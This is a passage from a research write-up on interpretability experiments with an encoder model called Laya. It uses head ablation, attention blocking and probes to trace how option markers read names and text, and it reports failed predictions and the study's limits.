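The attention weights were a useful hint about which layers mattered, but not about which heads did. Across the 13 windows, the markers' average attention to their own names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the drop in name-following under blocking. The windows overlap, so this figure rests on fewer than 13 independent values.

The researchers tested each of the 448 heads by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over 80 ordinary inputs. They measured how much this reduced the lead of the option with the right name over the option with the right description. The size of this effect had almost no correlation with how much the head attended to the names (rank correlation 0.01).

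Head 1 in layer 16 put 74.8 percent of its attention on the names, more than any other head, but it is not among the 20 heads with the largest effects. Head 4 in layer 15 put almost no attention on the names, yet ablating it lowered name-following by 8.8 points, and no other head had a larger effect. That drop is only seven questions out of 80, so it could be due to chance.

The correlation of 0.01 may understate how informative attention weights are. Ablating a head removes everything it does, including any changes it makes to the name tokens that other heads then use, whereas the attention figure covers only the edges from markers to names. Blocking just those edges in one head at a time would be a fairer comparison.

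Ablating many heads together did reduce name-following, but it also reduced accuracy. On failures and sentiments, ablating the ten heads with the largest effects lowered name-following from 75.0 to 66.9 percent, while ablating ten random heads lowered it to 73.6 percent. Ablating the top 80 lowered it to 29.4 percent, but accuracy with the original names fell to 41.9 percent. Blocking the name edges in four layers reduced name-following more and did far less damage. Self-repair may also hide part of what a single head contributes.

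The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a hidden state. The probes identified an option's name from its marker at layer 0 with at least 90 percent accuracy, although blocking the names in the early layers had almost no effect on the model's choices. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a successful probe only as evidence of correlation.

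### How the text reaches the answer

The last row of the blocking table shows that blocking the markers from the text in all 28 encoder layers left accuracy at 90.3 percent. Laya must still have used the text, because the options in each set stay the same from question to question and the text determines which one is right. Guessing would give about 24 percent on this sample.

Information from the text could have reached the markers in two ways despite the block. The names, descriptions and question tokens can attend to the text in the encoder and pass its information to the markers. The markers can also attend to the text themselves in the option head, which comes after the blocked layers. In the first layer of that head, 19.2 percent of the markers' attention went to the text.

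Published descriptions of the option head differ on whether this second route exists. Khan and Logesh L (2026), in *Maya a1*, describe a head that exchanges information only between markers, which would leave relays as the only explanation. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a head that "mixes the positions", and *Deneb-Vritra* says the head mixes all tokens. The measured attention supports the last description, because a head that received only markers could not attend to the text.

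The researchers also skipped the option head and passed the encoder's marker states straight to the scoring network. Accuracy was 89.4 percent, so the head is hardly needed when every edge in the encoder is open. But with those edges open, the markers could attend to the text directly in the encoder. The study includes no run that both skips the head and blocks the markers from the text.

| Route for the text | Markers blocked from text | Option head skipped | Both |
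|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reads in the encoder | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Option head | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Relays in the encoder | Open | Open | Open |
| Accuracy | 90.3% | 89.4% | Not tested |

If accuracy stayed near 90 percent in the missing run, relays would be enough to sustain it. If accuracy collapsed, the direct reads and the option head must each have compensated for the other when it was blocked.

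Relays seem more likely. When the researchers deleted the descriptions and hid the names in every encoder layer, the markers could still attend to the names in the option head, but accuracy fell below chance. The head therefore seems poor at fetching information that the encoder hasn't already delivered. The probes also suggest relays. They can identify each marker's name from layer 0, so the markers probably receive something more in layers 14 to 17, such as how well the name fits the text. Both arguments are indirect, and the missing run would need only another 320 forward passes.

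Emptying the text, which comes last in Laya's input, would check such a block just as the equal-length swap does. Azizi and colleagues count how often a model gives the same answer with the real text as with an empty one. In one of their tests, where the two options had meaningful names, a Laya checkpoint gave the same answer for 63 percent of items. If the block closes every route from the text, the share should be 100 percent.

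### Failed predictions and limits

The researchers wrote down 12 numerical predictions before running the experiments, and 9 were wrong. They expected the markers to read names in the first eight layers, but blocking only those layers would have missed the reading altogether. They also expected the ten most important heads to account for at least half of the summed effect of all heads (the figure was 29 percent), and removing the option head to lower accuracy by more than 30 points (it fell by 0.9). No third party time-stamped the predictions, but the researchers are unlikely to have invented nine wrong ones afterwards.

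The data are synthetic. One language model wrote all the questions and labels, although a second model agreed with 94 to 99 percent of the labels, depending on the set. The inputs were also short, averaging 101 tokens. In 18 of Laya's 28 layers, each token can attend only to tokens within 64 positions on either side, so information may take different routes in a long document.

The swap moves each name to a new position, so the order of the options may also affect how often the model follows the name. Khan and Logesh L found that reordering the options changed the released model's answer on 25.8 percent of questions, compared with 7.2 percent for a version fine-tuned with shuffled options. The main model in the Laya study was also fine-tuned with shuffled options, so order is a bigger concern for the released model.

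Blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered name-following in all five checkpoints tested. It fell from 64.4 to 17.5 percent in the checkpoint trained without failures and sentiments, and less sharply, from 54.1 to 28.1 percent, in the released model. All five share one architecture, and another encoder might read names in different layers. VON normally receives no names, so it has no name edges to block.
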